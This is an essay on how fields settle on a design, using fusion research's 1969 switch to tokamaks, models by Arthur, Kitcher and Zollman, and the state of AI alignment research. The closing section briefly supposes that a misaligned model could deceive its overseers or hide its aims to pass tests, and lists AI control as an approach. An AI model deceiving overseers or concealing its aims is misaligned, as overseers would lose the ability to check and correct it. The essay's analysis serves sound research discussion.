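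Lakatos's account fits the stellarator's return better than Kuhn's does. Lakatos, who headed one discussion of crucial experiments "the end of instant rationality", thought that scientists recognise an experiment as crucial only in hindsight and that a programme in trouble can recover. The stellarator programme did recover. In the 1980s theorists predicted that a suitably shaped field would keep trapped particles from drifting out, and experiments on Wendelstein 7-X later confirmed this.

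### Laudan on working with an idea and believing it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Larry Laudan held that scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is currently solving them fastest. A physicist can therefore reasonably build a machine without believing that it is the best route to a reactor.

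The distinction between pursuing a design and accepting it describes 1969 better than Kuhn or Lakatos does. Five American laboratories proposed tokamaks or something close to them while the temperature of T-3 was still in dispute. Artsimovich advised the AEC to wait a year or two before trusting his interpretation, and the AEC kept raising its spending on theta pinches. In 1974 Livermore's Kenneth Fowler supported a large tokamak while continuing to build mirrors, which is inconsistent only if pursuing a design means accepting it. By 1980 even Furth regarded both the tokamak and the stellarator as adequate.

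Laudan's rule for pursuit, however, requires measuring the rate of progress, and the two measures available in 1969 gave opposite results. The table compares the tokamak with Ohkawa's octopole and Model C.

| Machine | Earlier result (Bohm times) | Later result (Bohm times) | Triple product in 1969 (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopole | about 10 (1967) | about 300 (1969) | 6 × 10¹³ |
| Tokamak | about 10 (1965) | 10 to 30 (1968) | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
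| Model C | about 1 | about 1 | 1 × 10¹⁴ |

The octopole's confinement, measured in Bohm times, improved thirtyfold in about two years, while the tokamak's improved at most threefold in three. By that measure, most physicists following Laudan's rule would have moved to octopoles. But the tokamak was far ahead of both rivals in triple product.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty in general terms, suggesting that whether the problem of the planets counts as one problem or eight depends on the research tradition. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, also criticises the rule for pursuit, with cognitive science as her main example. Fusion physicists agreed on the weighting fairly quickly because they all wanted a reactor, and a reactor needs a hot plasma. Their agreement came from the purpose of the work, not from Laudan's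 rule.

### Technological paradigms

Some scholars of technology applied Kuhn's idea to cases in which engineers, rather than theorists, settle on an approach. In his study of the turbojet, the historian Edward Constant defined a technological paradigm as a community's accepted way of doing a technical job, such as driving an aircraft with a piston engine and a propeller. Engineers may abandon a paradigm that still works well if science gives them good reason to expect it to fail under conditions they have not yet reached. Constant called such an expected failure a presumptive anomaly. In the 1930s propeller aircraft were still getting faster, but aerodynamics showed that propellers would lose efficiency near the speed of sound.

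Fusion physicists repeatedly faced presumptive anomalies, or well-founded predictions that a design would fail, but they gave more weight to measured success, even when it was small. Spitzer correctly objected that a tokamak's current could not last, but laboratories built tokamaks anyway once T-3 worked. Princeton responded to the predicted collapse at reactor temperatures by building a machine to test it.

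The turbojet, Constant's example, also replaced engines that already worked and were in wide use. In 1969 no fusion machine produced useful power, so the tokamak had no accepted way of making fusion power to replace.

Giovanni Dosi, an Italian economist, developed a broader version. Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, proposed that technologies have paradigms which play a similar role to scientific ones. Cimoli and Dosi (1995), in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, set out three parts of the idea:

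1. A body of knowledge about how to solve problems, some of it tacit, which people hold as skill and cannot fully write down.
2. A shared sense among practitioners of how to do things and how to improve them.
3. A basic model of the artefact, which people modify step by step.

They call the path of improvement a trajectory and say that a few measurable characteristics can trace it. For an aircraft these include wing loading, take-off weight, speed and range.

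The tokamak has all of these. The basic model is a ring of coils, a transformer and a plasma current. Its characteristics are the ring radius, plasma radius, main field, current and heating power, all of which appear in the formula designers use to predict confinement time. Researchers shared a sense that they could improve the machine by making it larger or its field stronger, heating the plasma by other means as well as the current, and keeping the walls from contaminating the plasma. Some of the skill was hard to write down. The Princeton and Oak Ridge groups had spent years handling hot plasmas and driving currents or injecting particles, and a written description of T-3 could not have replaced this experience.

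Cimoli and Dosi also argue that imbalances created by technical change partly drive further change. A faster machine tool, for example, needs a harder cutting material, which forces changes in other parts. On PLT, stronger heating brought in more impurities, which forced the group to change the limiter and the walls. The bursts that came with H-mode also led one company to choose a new plasma shape. Cimoli and Dosi call this kind of learning local because people look for improvements close to what they already know how to build.

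The theory does not fit the switch well, however. Cimoli and Dosi link breaks in a trajectory to radical changes in the knowledge behind it, and in 1969 there was no such change. Princeton kept its theorists and its main coils when it switched. The stellarator's return fits Cimoli and Dosi's account better, because it depended on new theory and on computers that could search for complicated field shapes.

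They also expect copying to be slow where know-how is tacit. They compare it to cooking, where people with the same recipe produce very different meals. The first American tokamak exceeded T-3's electron temperature soon after it started, so either the necessary know-how was already common or less of it was tacit than they would expect.

A larger problem is that Dosi's theory is about firms that imitate, innovate, gain customers or close down, and fusion had no customers. The STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* stresses that, for Dosi, technical progress comes from technical and economic interactions together. In fusion, laboratory directors and government committees chose the designs, mostly with public money, and a poor design could survive for decades if an agency paid for it.

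### The best description

Dosi's technological paradigm fits best, with Laudan's idea of pursuit added to explain the decision of 1969. Dosi's account requires only that the laboratories came to share a basic machine and a way of improving it, which they did. It allows for earlier agreement on plasma theory and for other designs to survive, as they did. Its weakness on markets matters less for fusion, where everyone judged machines by how close they came to a reactor. The triple product partly served the purpose that prices and sales serve for aircraft, though it took no account of cost or of whether a machine could run steadily.

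Kuhn's account is useful for the years after the switch, when tokamak groups worked on the same set of puzzles and each new machine made the next one easier to justify. It is least useful for the later return to stellarators. If the tokamak had been a paradigm in his wide sense, the physicists who returned would have had to break with their colleagues and persuade them to see plasmas differently. Instead, the Garching group reported its stellarator's confinement in the usual units, and the tokamak physicists in Princeton could see from the numbers that it had worked.

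## Why a field settles on one design, and when it settles too early

By the late 1970s the tokamak laboratories shared a basic machine and a way of improving it, which is what Dosi meant by a technological paradigm. That concept does not explain why so many laboratories adopted the tokamak, or establish whether they were wise to. A design may win because it is the best one available, or because it gets ahead early by luck and its lead gives later laboratories a reason to adopt it. Economists have modelled how an early lead can determine which design wins, and philosophers of science have modelled how a field should divide its researchers between a favoured design and its rivals.

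### Increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur studied choices in which each person who adopts an option makes it more attractive to the next person. His simplest example is an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Neither side is better, but once one side is far enough ahead, every new driver chooses it. Many technologies are partly like this, because people learn how to improve a machine by using it.

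Arthur (1983) turned the idea into a model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Half are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who prefer B. An adopter's payoff has a fixed part, a or b, which reflects natural preference, and a part that grows with the number of earlier adopters of the same technology, n_A or n_B.

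| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

An S-type gives up B when the payoff from A is larger, which happens when

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

Suppose an S-type values design B at 10 and design A at 5, a preference gap of 5, while an R-type values A at 10 and B at 5. Each earlier adopter of a design adds 1 to its value.

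| Adopters of A | Adopters of B | S-type's payoff from A | S-type's payoff from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 12 | B |
| 7 | 2 | 12 | 12 | either |
| 8 | 2 | 13 | 12 | A |

Once A's lead passes 5, even people who would rather have B choose A. Each choice adds to the lead, so nobody chooses B again, an outcome Arthur called lock-in.

Until then the lead goes up or down by one at random with each arrival, and sooner or later it passes 5 in one direction or the other. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online account of the mathematics, indifferent people toss a coin, and lock-in then takes about 30 adopters on average. A and B start with equal chances of winning. A's chance rises to 59 per cent if the first adopter is an R-type, and to 78 per cent if A leads by three. Even if 60 per cent of all adopters prefer A, B takes the whole market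 about one time in ten.

Stronger returns make luck matter more. If each earlier adopter adds 2 instead of 1, a lead of three adopters is enough for lock-in, which takes nine adopters on average. The technology the first adopter prefers then has a 67 per cent chance of winning.

Arthur published the final version of the model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which became one of the most cited papers in economics. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits it with showing that whether markets choose the best technology depends on how returns behave. Arthur concluded that after lock-in, a small government subsidy to the losing technology changes nobody's choice, while one large enough to change choices can drive out the winner.

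He also described when lock-in fails to happen. Both technologies can survive if the gains from experience run out, or if each suits different users. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine survived until the 1920s for the second reason, because one spun faster and the other could handle more grades of cotton.

### Increasing returns among tokamaks

A laboratory that built a tokamak in 1979 could learn from the hundred or so already running. It could predict its machine's confinement time from pooled tokamak data, buy or copy a laser scattering system like the one Culham had taken to Moscow, and hire people who had run one on a tokamak. Experiments on the Princeton Large Torus had shown which metals to keep away from a beam-heated plasma. A laboratory that built a stellarator that year could use some of this, since the lasers and beams work on any plasma, but it had far fewer machines like its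 own to learn from.

*Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, distinguishes returns of this sort, which come from learning, from those that come from compatibility. A railway gains from using the same track gauge as its neighbours even if nobody has learned anything. Tokamaks benefited a little from both. Results from a new tokamak were easy to compare with those from other tokamaks, and so easy to publish, while results from an unusual machine needed more explaining.

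But returns to adoption do not explain the switch of 1969. All nine tokamaks running in 1968 were in the Soviet Union, and they persuaded nobody in the West. In Arthur's terms, the fixed part of the payoff changed the next year. T-3's temperature made the tokamak itself look better, and the Princeton physicists, who had been as firmly S-types as anyone in the world, changed their preference. The number of earlier adopters began to matter only a few years later, when it was large enough to add noticeably to the payoff.

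Arthur's adopters also differ from fusion laboratories in that they never change their choice. Princeton and Culham both converted stellarators into tokamaks, so lock-in was weak while machines were small. It became much stronger once machines cost as much as the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor or ITER, because nobody can convert ITER into a stellarator by changing some coils.

One passage in the 1983 paper fits fusion better than the model does. Arthur thought that, in the most common real case, people adopt a technology for reasons that are good at the time and keep it after conditions change. One of the arguments that saved T-3 was that a tokamak carries more current, which mattered when the current was the only thing heating the plasma. Neutral beams had nearly removed that advantage by the end of the 1970s, but the hundred tokamaks remained.

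### The light-water reactor

Nuclear fission has a better-known case of possible lock-in. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry heat away from the uranium and to slow the neutrons so that they split more of it. The US Navy developed the type for submarines, which need a compact reactor more than a cheap one. America's first full-scale nuclear power station, opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, used it too. Canada developed heavy-water reactors, and Britain and France began with reactors that used graphite and gas, but the light-water type came to dominate the world market.

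The economist Robin Cowan studied this history in his thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, and in a 1990 article. He thought there was mounting evidence that the light-water reactor was inferior to its rivals. He also ran simulations of choices like Arthur's, which supported the conjectures that stronger learning effects make a market lock in sooner and make it more likely to lock in an inferior technology. Both make sense if people discover how good a technology is only by using it. Strong learning then gives the technology people happen to try first a large advantage before anyone knows much about the others.

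The American government did much to create that advantage. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) estimates that the AEC accounted for about 20 per cent of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10 per cent by the early 1960s. Power reactors took around 40 per cent of the AEC's share. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also protected reactor owners from most of the cost of an accident. The study estimates, with much uncertainty, that by 2005 this protection had been worth at least as much as everything the AEC spent on civilian power reactors between 1954 and 1972.

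The same agency paid for American fusion research, but it had less influence on the choice of design and mostly followed the laboratories. In fission it had its own aim of getting American industry to build reactors quickly, so it favoured the type that was ready.

Because competing reactor designs also worked, Cowan could ask whether the light-water reactor was inferior to them. Heavy-water and gas-cooled reactors have sold electricity for decades, so an economist can compare their costs with those of light-water reactors, even if the comparison is hard. No fusion design has sold any electricity, so anyone who suspects that the tokamak also won despite being inferior has much weaker evidence.

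### Dominant designs

In the 1970s, the American management researchers William Abernathy and James Utterback described a similar pattern in manufacturing. When a product such as the car is new, makers try many versions, because neither they nor their customers know what it should be. Once one version becomes standard, makers compete on price instead of basic form, so most invention goes into manufacturing and large changes to the product become rare. Abernathy and Utterback also argued that the conditions that favour rapid invention differ from those that favour high output.

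Fusion up to 1969 looks like the early stage of this pattern. After 1969 most new ideas, such as stretched plasma shapes and superconducting coils, were modifications of the tokamak. But the later stage never came. Nobody has made tokamaks in quantity, so the design became dominant without being tested by customers, as a car design is. This may be why the field could open up again so easily. Most of the 53 companies in the 2025 survey are trying something other than a tokamak, so fusion now looks more like a young industry than a mature one.

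### How many people should work on the less promising idea

Arthur's adopters want the best tool for themselves. Researchers also share the aim that somebody should find an answer, and they may serve it badly if they all choose the most promising line of research. Kitcher (1990) illustrates this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. Each is more likely to find it by X-ray photography than by guessing and building models, so they all rationally use X-rays. None of them has found the structure, because only the models would have worked.

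He then calculates how a wise ruler would assign N scientists to two methods. The chance that a method succeeds rises with the number n working on it, quickly at first and then more slowly:

P(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. If only one of the two methods can work, the community's chance is the sum of the two, and it is highest when the number on the better method is

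n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k)

Suppose there are 100 physicists, k is 0.05, and a stellarator is half as promising as a tokamak, with p₂ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.5.

| On the tokamak | On the stellarator | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 72 | 28 | 67% |
| 57 | 43 | 69% |

The best division of researchers is nearly even, although one design is twice as promising as the other. This is because the last few dozen people add almost nothing to the tokamak's chance of success but would add a lot to the stellarator's.

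The middle row shows what happens if the physicists care only about winning a prize. Kitcher assumes that everyone on the successful method is equally likely to win it, so a physicist's chance of winning with a method is its chance of success divided by the number of people working on it. Some physicists therefore leave the crowded method for the empty one, until nobody can improve their chances by moving. In this example they stop at 72 and 28, which is close to the best division, and they do far better than if each had backed the likelier design. Kitcher concluded that ambition can be useful to a community.

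He also argued that Laudan's distinction between believing a theory and working on it does not remove the difficulty. Someone who wants only to hold true beliefs has no reason to work on a theory that is probably false. Working on it is reasonable only for someone who counts on others to work on the likelier one.

His result depends on the size of the community, because division is best only if ln(p₁/p₂) is less than kN. With ten physicists instead of 100, kN is 0.5 and ln 2 is 0.69, so all ten should build tokamaks. At the time of the switch in 1969, fusion was a small field and a laboratory had money for one large machine at most, which favoured concentrating on one design. The American budget then grew quickly, which gave the field more reason to divide its effort. But machines also became much larger, so each extra physicist or million dollars achieved less, and k fell while N rose. Nobody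 has estimated which effect was greater.

Some of Kitcher's assumptions make dividing effort look better than it is. In fusion, both designs may work. If their chances are independent, the 57 and 43 division gives a 59 per cent chance of success instead of 69. If both depend on the same unknown, such as how turbulence behaves in a very large plasma, the gain from dividing is smaller still.

Kitcher's second version of the model, in which a method achieves almost nothing until it has enough people, then improves quickly as more join, then levels off, suits big machines better. Suppose 30 people are enough to achieve all that either method can. If all 100 physicists work on the tokamak, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize. One who leaves to build a stellarator alone has less than a 0.1% chance. At least eight have to leave together before leaving improves their chances. Kitcher's solution is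 a laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once. In the 1970s only institutions such as Garching, which could decide to keep building stellarators and had the staff to do it, could keep the design alive, because a single enthusiast at Princeton had too little chance of success working alone.

Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), extended the argument to the priority rule, the custom of giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He treats the rule as a way to spread researchers over rival programmes and argues that it suits cases in which a second success adds little for society. Finding a molecule's structure is one such case, but a second working fusion design might be cheaper or easier to run than the first, so the priority rule probably sends too few people to the alternatives.

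Felipe Romero's *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) describes how giving credit for being first also discourages scientists from repeating each other's work, because the second person to get a result receives little or no credit. Culham's team spent months checking another group's claim, but unlike most teams that repeat others' work, it had an invitation, an instrument to demonstrate and a result important enough for *Nature*.

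Differences in temperament can also help spread scientists across approaches, as ambition does in Kitcher's account. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates researchers exploring a map on which each place is an approach to a problem and its height is the value of what can be learned there. Followers go where others have already done well, and mavericks avoid places that others have tried. Mixed groups did best in many kinds of research, partly because the mavericks led the followers to new places. Golovin and Yavlinsky's small group, which kept working on the tokamak while most of the Kurchatov Institute built pinches, behaved like mavericks.

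### When more communication makes a group wrong

In Kitcher's examples everybody knows how promising each method is. In practice researchers learn this from experiments, and how they share results affects what they end up believing. Zollman (2007) studied this with a simulation based on a model by two economists. Each researcher repeatedly chooses between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Those who think the new method is probably better try it a fixed number of times per round. Everyone then uses the standard rules of probability to update their confidence in it, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone gives up the new method, nobody produces more evidence about it, and the group stays with the old one for good.

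Zollman varied how many of their colleagues' results the researchers could see. In the sparsest arrangement, a ring, each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, and in the densest everyone saw everything. Densely connected groups agreed sooner but were more often wrong. He called this trade-off between speed and reliability robust.

A small example shows why sharing can do harm. Suppose the old method works 50 per cent of the time, and the new one works either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent of the time. The new method is in fact better, and ten researchers are each 55 per cent confident of this. Each tries it 1,000 times. The left-hand column of results gives the chance that one round of bad luck pushes a researcher's confidence below 50 per cent, so that she stops trying the method.

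| Results each researcher sees | Gives up, if the difference is 0.1 point | Gives up, if the difference is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | 5% | 21% |
| Her own and two neighbours' | 15% | 12% |
| All ten | 24% | 2% |

When the methods differ only slightly, 1,000 trials give little evidence about which is better, so a researcher who sees only her own results hardly changes her mind and keeps going. If ten researchers share their results, each sees 10,000 trials, which move her more but are still mostly noise. Because they all see the same noise, there is a 24 per cent chance that all ten stop in the first round and never return to the better method. When researchers see only their own results, at least one almost certainly continues.

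The right-hand column illustrates the objection. In 2017 the philosophers Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the numbers in Zollman's simulation and found that sparse communication has an advantage only when the problem is hard, meaning that the two methods differ very little, there are few trials or the group is small. With a difference of one percentage point, sharing everything already cuts the risk from 21 per cent to 2. They concluded that telling real scientists to communicate less would be bad advice.

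Stubbornness can preserve variety even when people aren't kept apart. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) found that people who start with extreme beliefs go on testing a method after others have dropped it. Its historical example is the stomach ulcer. After a large study in the 1950s failed to find bacteria in the stomach, most researchers stopped looking, and it took about thirty years for others to show that bacteria cause most ulcers. But a group that is both poorly connected and stubborn never agrees. A field does best with variety that lasts long enough to test each option and then ends. *Better than Best* found in simulations that some variety also survives when people copy any solution better than their own, and that such groups can do better than groups whose members always copy the best one. The laboratories that changed something whenever they copied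 T-3 were perhaps preserving variety by accident.

Fusion research came close to the failure that Zollman describes just as communication improved. While the programmes were secret, the Soviet group worked on its tokamak knowing almost nothing about Princeton's work. After Kurchatov saw the stellarator at Geneva, he nearly made Yavlinsky drop T-3, which would have ended the only tokamak programme in the world.

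By 1969 it had become easy to settle how hot the plasma in T-3 was. The laser's error was far smaller than the gap between the two disputed temperatures, so chance errors could not plausibly have misled the field, and it did no harm that everybody heard the result at once. But finding the best design for a power station was very hard and still is, and the fast, well-connected communication that was safe for settling the temperature may have been too fast for choosing a design.

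### Did fusion settle too early?

The best reason to think the field settled too early is that it condemned the stellarator on little evidence, mainly from Princeton's thin machines. Princeton then rebuilt Model C as a tokamak, which left the West without a big stellarator. The Garching group's good stellarator result of 1980 required neutral beams and careful control of the coil current, but no new theory or powerful computer. Princeton already had beams on a tokamak in 1973, so somebody with a suitable stellarator could perhaps have achieved the same result about five years earlier.

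The stellarator has also done well on modest resources. Between 1969 and 2017, its best triple product grew by a factor about 15 times the tokamak's, though the comparison favors the stellarator because its starting point, Model C, performed so poorly. Even so, a design that most of the field had dropped reached a level in 2017 that tokamaks had passed by 1984, which suggests that it still had a future.

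However, much of what revived the stellarator came from the tokamak programme of the 1970s, including neutral beams, laser systems and experience in keeping metal out of a hot plasma. Wendelstein 7-X also depended on Boozer's theory of the 1980s and on computers that did not exist in 1970. More money for stellarators in the 1970s might have gone into large machines of the wrong shape. Such machines would have lost their heat through drifting particles at reactor temperatures, which would have given the design a worse reputation.

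The field also never committed to the tokamak as fully as the count of a hundred machines suggests. Los Alamos kept its theta pinches in the early 1970s, and Livermore was still building mirrors in 1980. Kitcher's wise ruler would have approved of keeping rivals, though perhaps not of these ones, since the money spent on theta pinches and mirrors might have kept a large stellarator running.

I would want three kinds of evidence before calling the choice a mistake. The first is what limited stellarators in the 1970s. Lock-in did real damage if the archives at Garching, Princeton or Kyoto hold proposals for a wide, beam-heated stellarator that a funder refused for lack of money, but little if the designers did not know what to propose. The second is how much progress each design has made per dollar since the 1980s, which nobody seems to have worked out carefully. The third is how the machines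 now under construction perform. The narrowing after 1969 will look like a mistake if disruptions make large tokamaks unusable as power stations, and like a good choice if SPARC and ITER work as planned.

### What T-3 had that other results lacked

A field can settle on one design through increasing returns and an early lead alone. The light-water reactor came to dominate without a measurement that everyone accepted, and drivers settle on a side of the road with no evidence at all. Settling because of evidence requires more, and the T-3 case suggests five conditions.

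A field seems to need an agreed measure of performance to settle on one design. Ohkawa's octopole had the longer confinement time measured in Bohm times, while T-3 had the higher triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. The octopole group could have kept claiming the lead if researchers had not shared the aim of building a reactor, for which the triple product was the relevant measure.

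A margin much larger than the measuring error does too. The advantage over Bohm's law that the Soviet group claimed in 1965 would have vanished if its temperature measurement had been wrong by a factor of three. The advantage found in 1969 was too large for measuring error to explain. Such a margin also makes full and fast communication safe in Zollman's simulations.

An independent check also looks necessary, and ZETA is a warning of what can happen without one. The check need not be a visit by rivals with their own instrument. Ioffe's mirror result won acceptance because other laboratories reproduced it, which was impossible for T-3 while nobody else had a tokamak. The laser measurement mattered most to Princeton, which had the most to lose, since other laboratories had proposed tokamaks without waiting for it.

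Tokamaks were cheap to copy, which affected how fast the field switched more than which design it chose. Princeton had its first tokamak running within months and could compare it with T-3 almost at once. If T-3 had been the size of ITER, the decision would have rested on one laser measurement for years, and few directors would have risked a whole programme on it. Light-water reactors spread despite being expensive, but governments paid much of the cost.

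The need for a funder ready to act is the hardest condition to judge. American laboratories first switched to tokamaks on roughly unchanged budgets, so in 1969 they only needed a funder that did not block them. But no laboratory could have paid for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor out of its existing budget. The field probably did not need a funder ready to act in order to choose the tokamak, but it did need one for everything that made the choice hard to reverse.

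## Whether AI alignment could settle in the same way

Fusion physicists in 1969 disagreed about which machine to build, but they all wanted a reactor and knew roughly what one would need. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, disagree about methods, about which systems to study, and to some extent even about what would count as success. Many of them call the field pre-paradigmatic, Kuhn's word for a field whose schools share no agreed achievement, and some hope it will settle on a common approach.

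### Who calls alignment pre-paradigmatic

*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short page about the research group Dovetail, uses the term in its usual sense. Alignment researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems but have no shared set of concepts, theories and methods. Dovetail works on agent foundations, which tries to say precisely what it means for something to have goals and act on them, so many of its projects are searches for definitions.

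John Wentworth, an independent researcher, drew a stronger conclusion in 2021. His research agenda, *The Plan*, starts by sorting out "our fundamental confusions about agency", and only then moves on to building an AI that learns human values correctly and optimises for them. He gave it a better than even chance of working in time, although he expected human-level AI in perhaps 10 to 15 years. In the 2023 version, he hoped to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. Researchers could then find a good target among those concepts and redirect the AI's own search towards it. In fusion, by contrast, laboratories copied T-3 long before anyone could explain how it lost its heat.

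Other researchers infer from Kuhn that they should explain their way of thinking at length so that a common view can form. Critics reply that, for Kuhn, a school wins by solving a few problems that its rivals also consider pressing. The T-3 result supports the critics, since its hot plasma, rather than Soviet theory, persuaded Princeton.

There is also an argument against deliberately trying to end the pre-paradigmatic period. A paradigm in the natural sciences explains a phenomenon, whereas alignment researchers have a practical problem to solve. They could unite around a theory of a basic concept such as agency, but such theories have often taken decades to become useful. They could instead settle on one definition of the problem, but that would be premature while nobody knows what future AI systems will be like or exactly what it would mean for them to behave well. On this view, several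 paradigms should coexist, and researchers should state the assumptions behind each.

One contributor to *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, an online discussion of agent foundations, worries that people who hear the label "pre-paradigmatic" dismiss foundational work as sitting around being confused for years.

### Those who think a paradigm already exists

Lee Sharkey works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the computations inside neural networks. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), he argues that his subfield has had a paradigm from the start, because it inherited nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience. Both fields assume that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread across many neurons. In both, showing that a particular neuron takes part in an interesting computation counts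 as a contribution.

Within this paradigm, Sharkey sees smaller waves. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021 and ended in difficulty because neurons can respond to several unrelated things. The second began in 2022, when researchers took up the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Their main method, sparse dictionary learning, describes the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few items from a long list. He thinks this wave entered a crisis in 2025. Short lists miss features, longer lists split one feature into several items, and the method has given mixed results on practical tasks. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.

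One commenter asked what word Sharkey would use for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter, and another thought it enough to say that the field lacks good paradigms. Sharkey conceded that interpretability could count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning, but he doubted that the question was "very action-relevant". He is probably right, because Kuhn came to accept that competing schools have their own paradigms, so calling a field pre-paradigmatic settles little. It matters more that interpretability researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, whereas the physicists who argued in 1968 about how hot T-3's electrons were agreed on what temperature meant.

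Other critics think alignment researchers have settled on too much without noticing. Tan Zhi-Xuan has criticised a "preferentist paradigm", in which researchers treat human values as a set of preferences to satisfy. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* builds on that criticism with a review of 94 papers on value alignment. It argues that this work often leaves "human values" undefined and seldom draws on the disciplines that have long studied them.

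### Three aims under one name

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, go further than calling the field immature. They distinguish three ideals that share the name:

- Task reliability, in which a system does what its developers want.
- Social judiciousness, in which the systems people actually use do not create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
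- Takeover avoidance, in which very capable future systems do not steer the world towards outcomes that people would reject.

Progress on one ideal of alignment can be a setback for another. A model that states fewer falsehoods is more reliable and spreads less misinformation. But someone worried about AI takeover may object to making a model more competent unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because a misaligned model that better understands its situation could deceive its overseers more effectively. Jha and colleagues do not expect one ideal to absorb the others, and they recommend separate reviewer pools and conferences for the different ideals.

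The technical approaches also have separate histories. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of the present work to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that listed five problems, including systems that exploit flaws in their reward. Several lines of research grew from it. The table lists the main competing approaches and the result that supporters of each would probably accept as success.

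| Approach | What researchers do | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | build a theory of goals and agency | a theory good enough to find and redirect an AI's aims |
| Mechanistic interpretability | break a trained network into parts | a few simple parts that together reproduce what the network does |
| Scalable oversight | train strong models under weaker supervisors | a strong model that behaves well although its supervisors cannot check all its work |
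| Alignment training | train a model against failures they can measure | fewer failures on tests nobody trained against, with no loss of ability |
| AI control | monitor and restrict a model that may be hostile | safeguards that hold when a model tries to evade them |
| Work on social effects | study systems in real use | systems that meet an outside standard, such as fairness |

Fusion physicists arguing over stellarators, pinches and tokamaks could compare every machine by its triple product. Approaches to AI alignment are harder to compare. A success in AI control would not change the model's aims, and a success in alignment training might not convince someone who works on agent foundations, because a model that hid its aims would pass the same tests.

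### What could play the part of temperature

In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study that came close to supplying such a column. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could find ways to correct misbehaviour in other models. They chose ten failures, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases with a scoring rule. For each benchmark the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

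closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the extra training, and 1 is a perfect score. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises poor results on any single benchmark. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third has an ordinary average of 57 per cent but a geometric mean of 40. A method that leaves any benchmark no better than before scores zero.

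Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on a failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one processor and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents never saw the test cases and could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. The evaluator disqualified any method that damaged the model's general abilities. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures.

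According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures that people had worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, while they paid people $150 an hour. Five agents would have beaten the best human idea for about $130, not counting the cost of processors, while a single human idea could cost $1,200. The leading methods also helped on a benchmark that the agents had not worked on and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

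The measure has several of the features that made temperature useful. It applies one rule to people and machines, outsiders can recalculate it, and Chen and colleagues have published their code. But it measures how much a method improved a particular model, so unlike temperature, it cannot be used to rank two models. Training that raises one model from 0.5 to 0.9 closes 80 per cent of the gap to 1, while training that raises another from 0.90 to 0.95 closes only 50 per cent but leaves the second model safer. The measure also has no value that corresponds to ignition.

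AI safety benchmarks are a weaker foundation than the physics of scattered light. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews about 210 of them. Only 38 per cent tie their definitions to an established framework, regulation or social standard, and 68 per cent test single exchanges, though most serious uses of AI involve more than one. The paper describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which researchers represent an idea such as honesty with a set of scenarios and then reduce the model's answers to a number. Nobody has calibrated these numbers against real harm. The Culham team, by contrast, calculated the speed of electrons from the width of the scattered light's spectrum, using a formula that nobody disputed.

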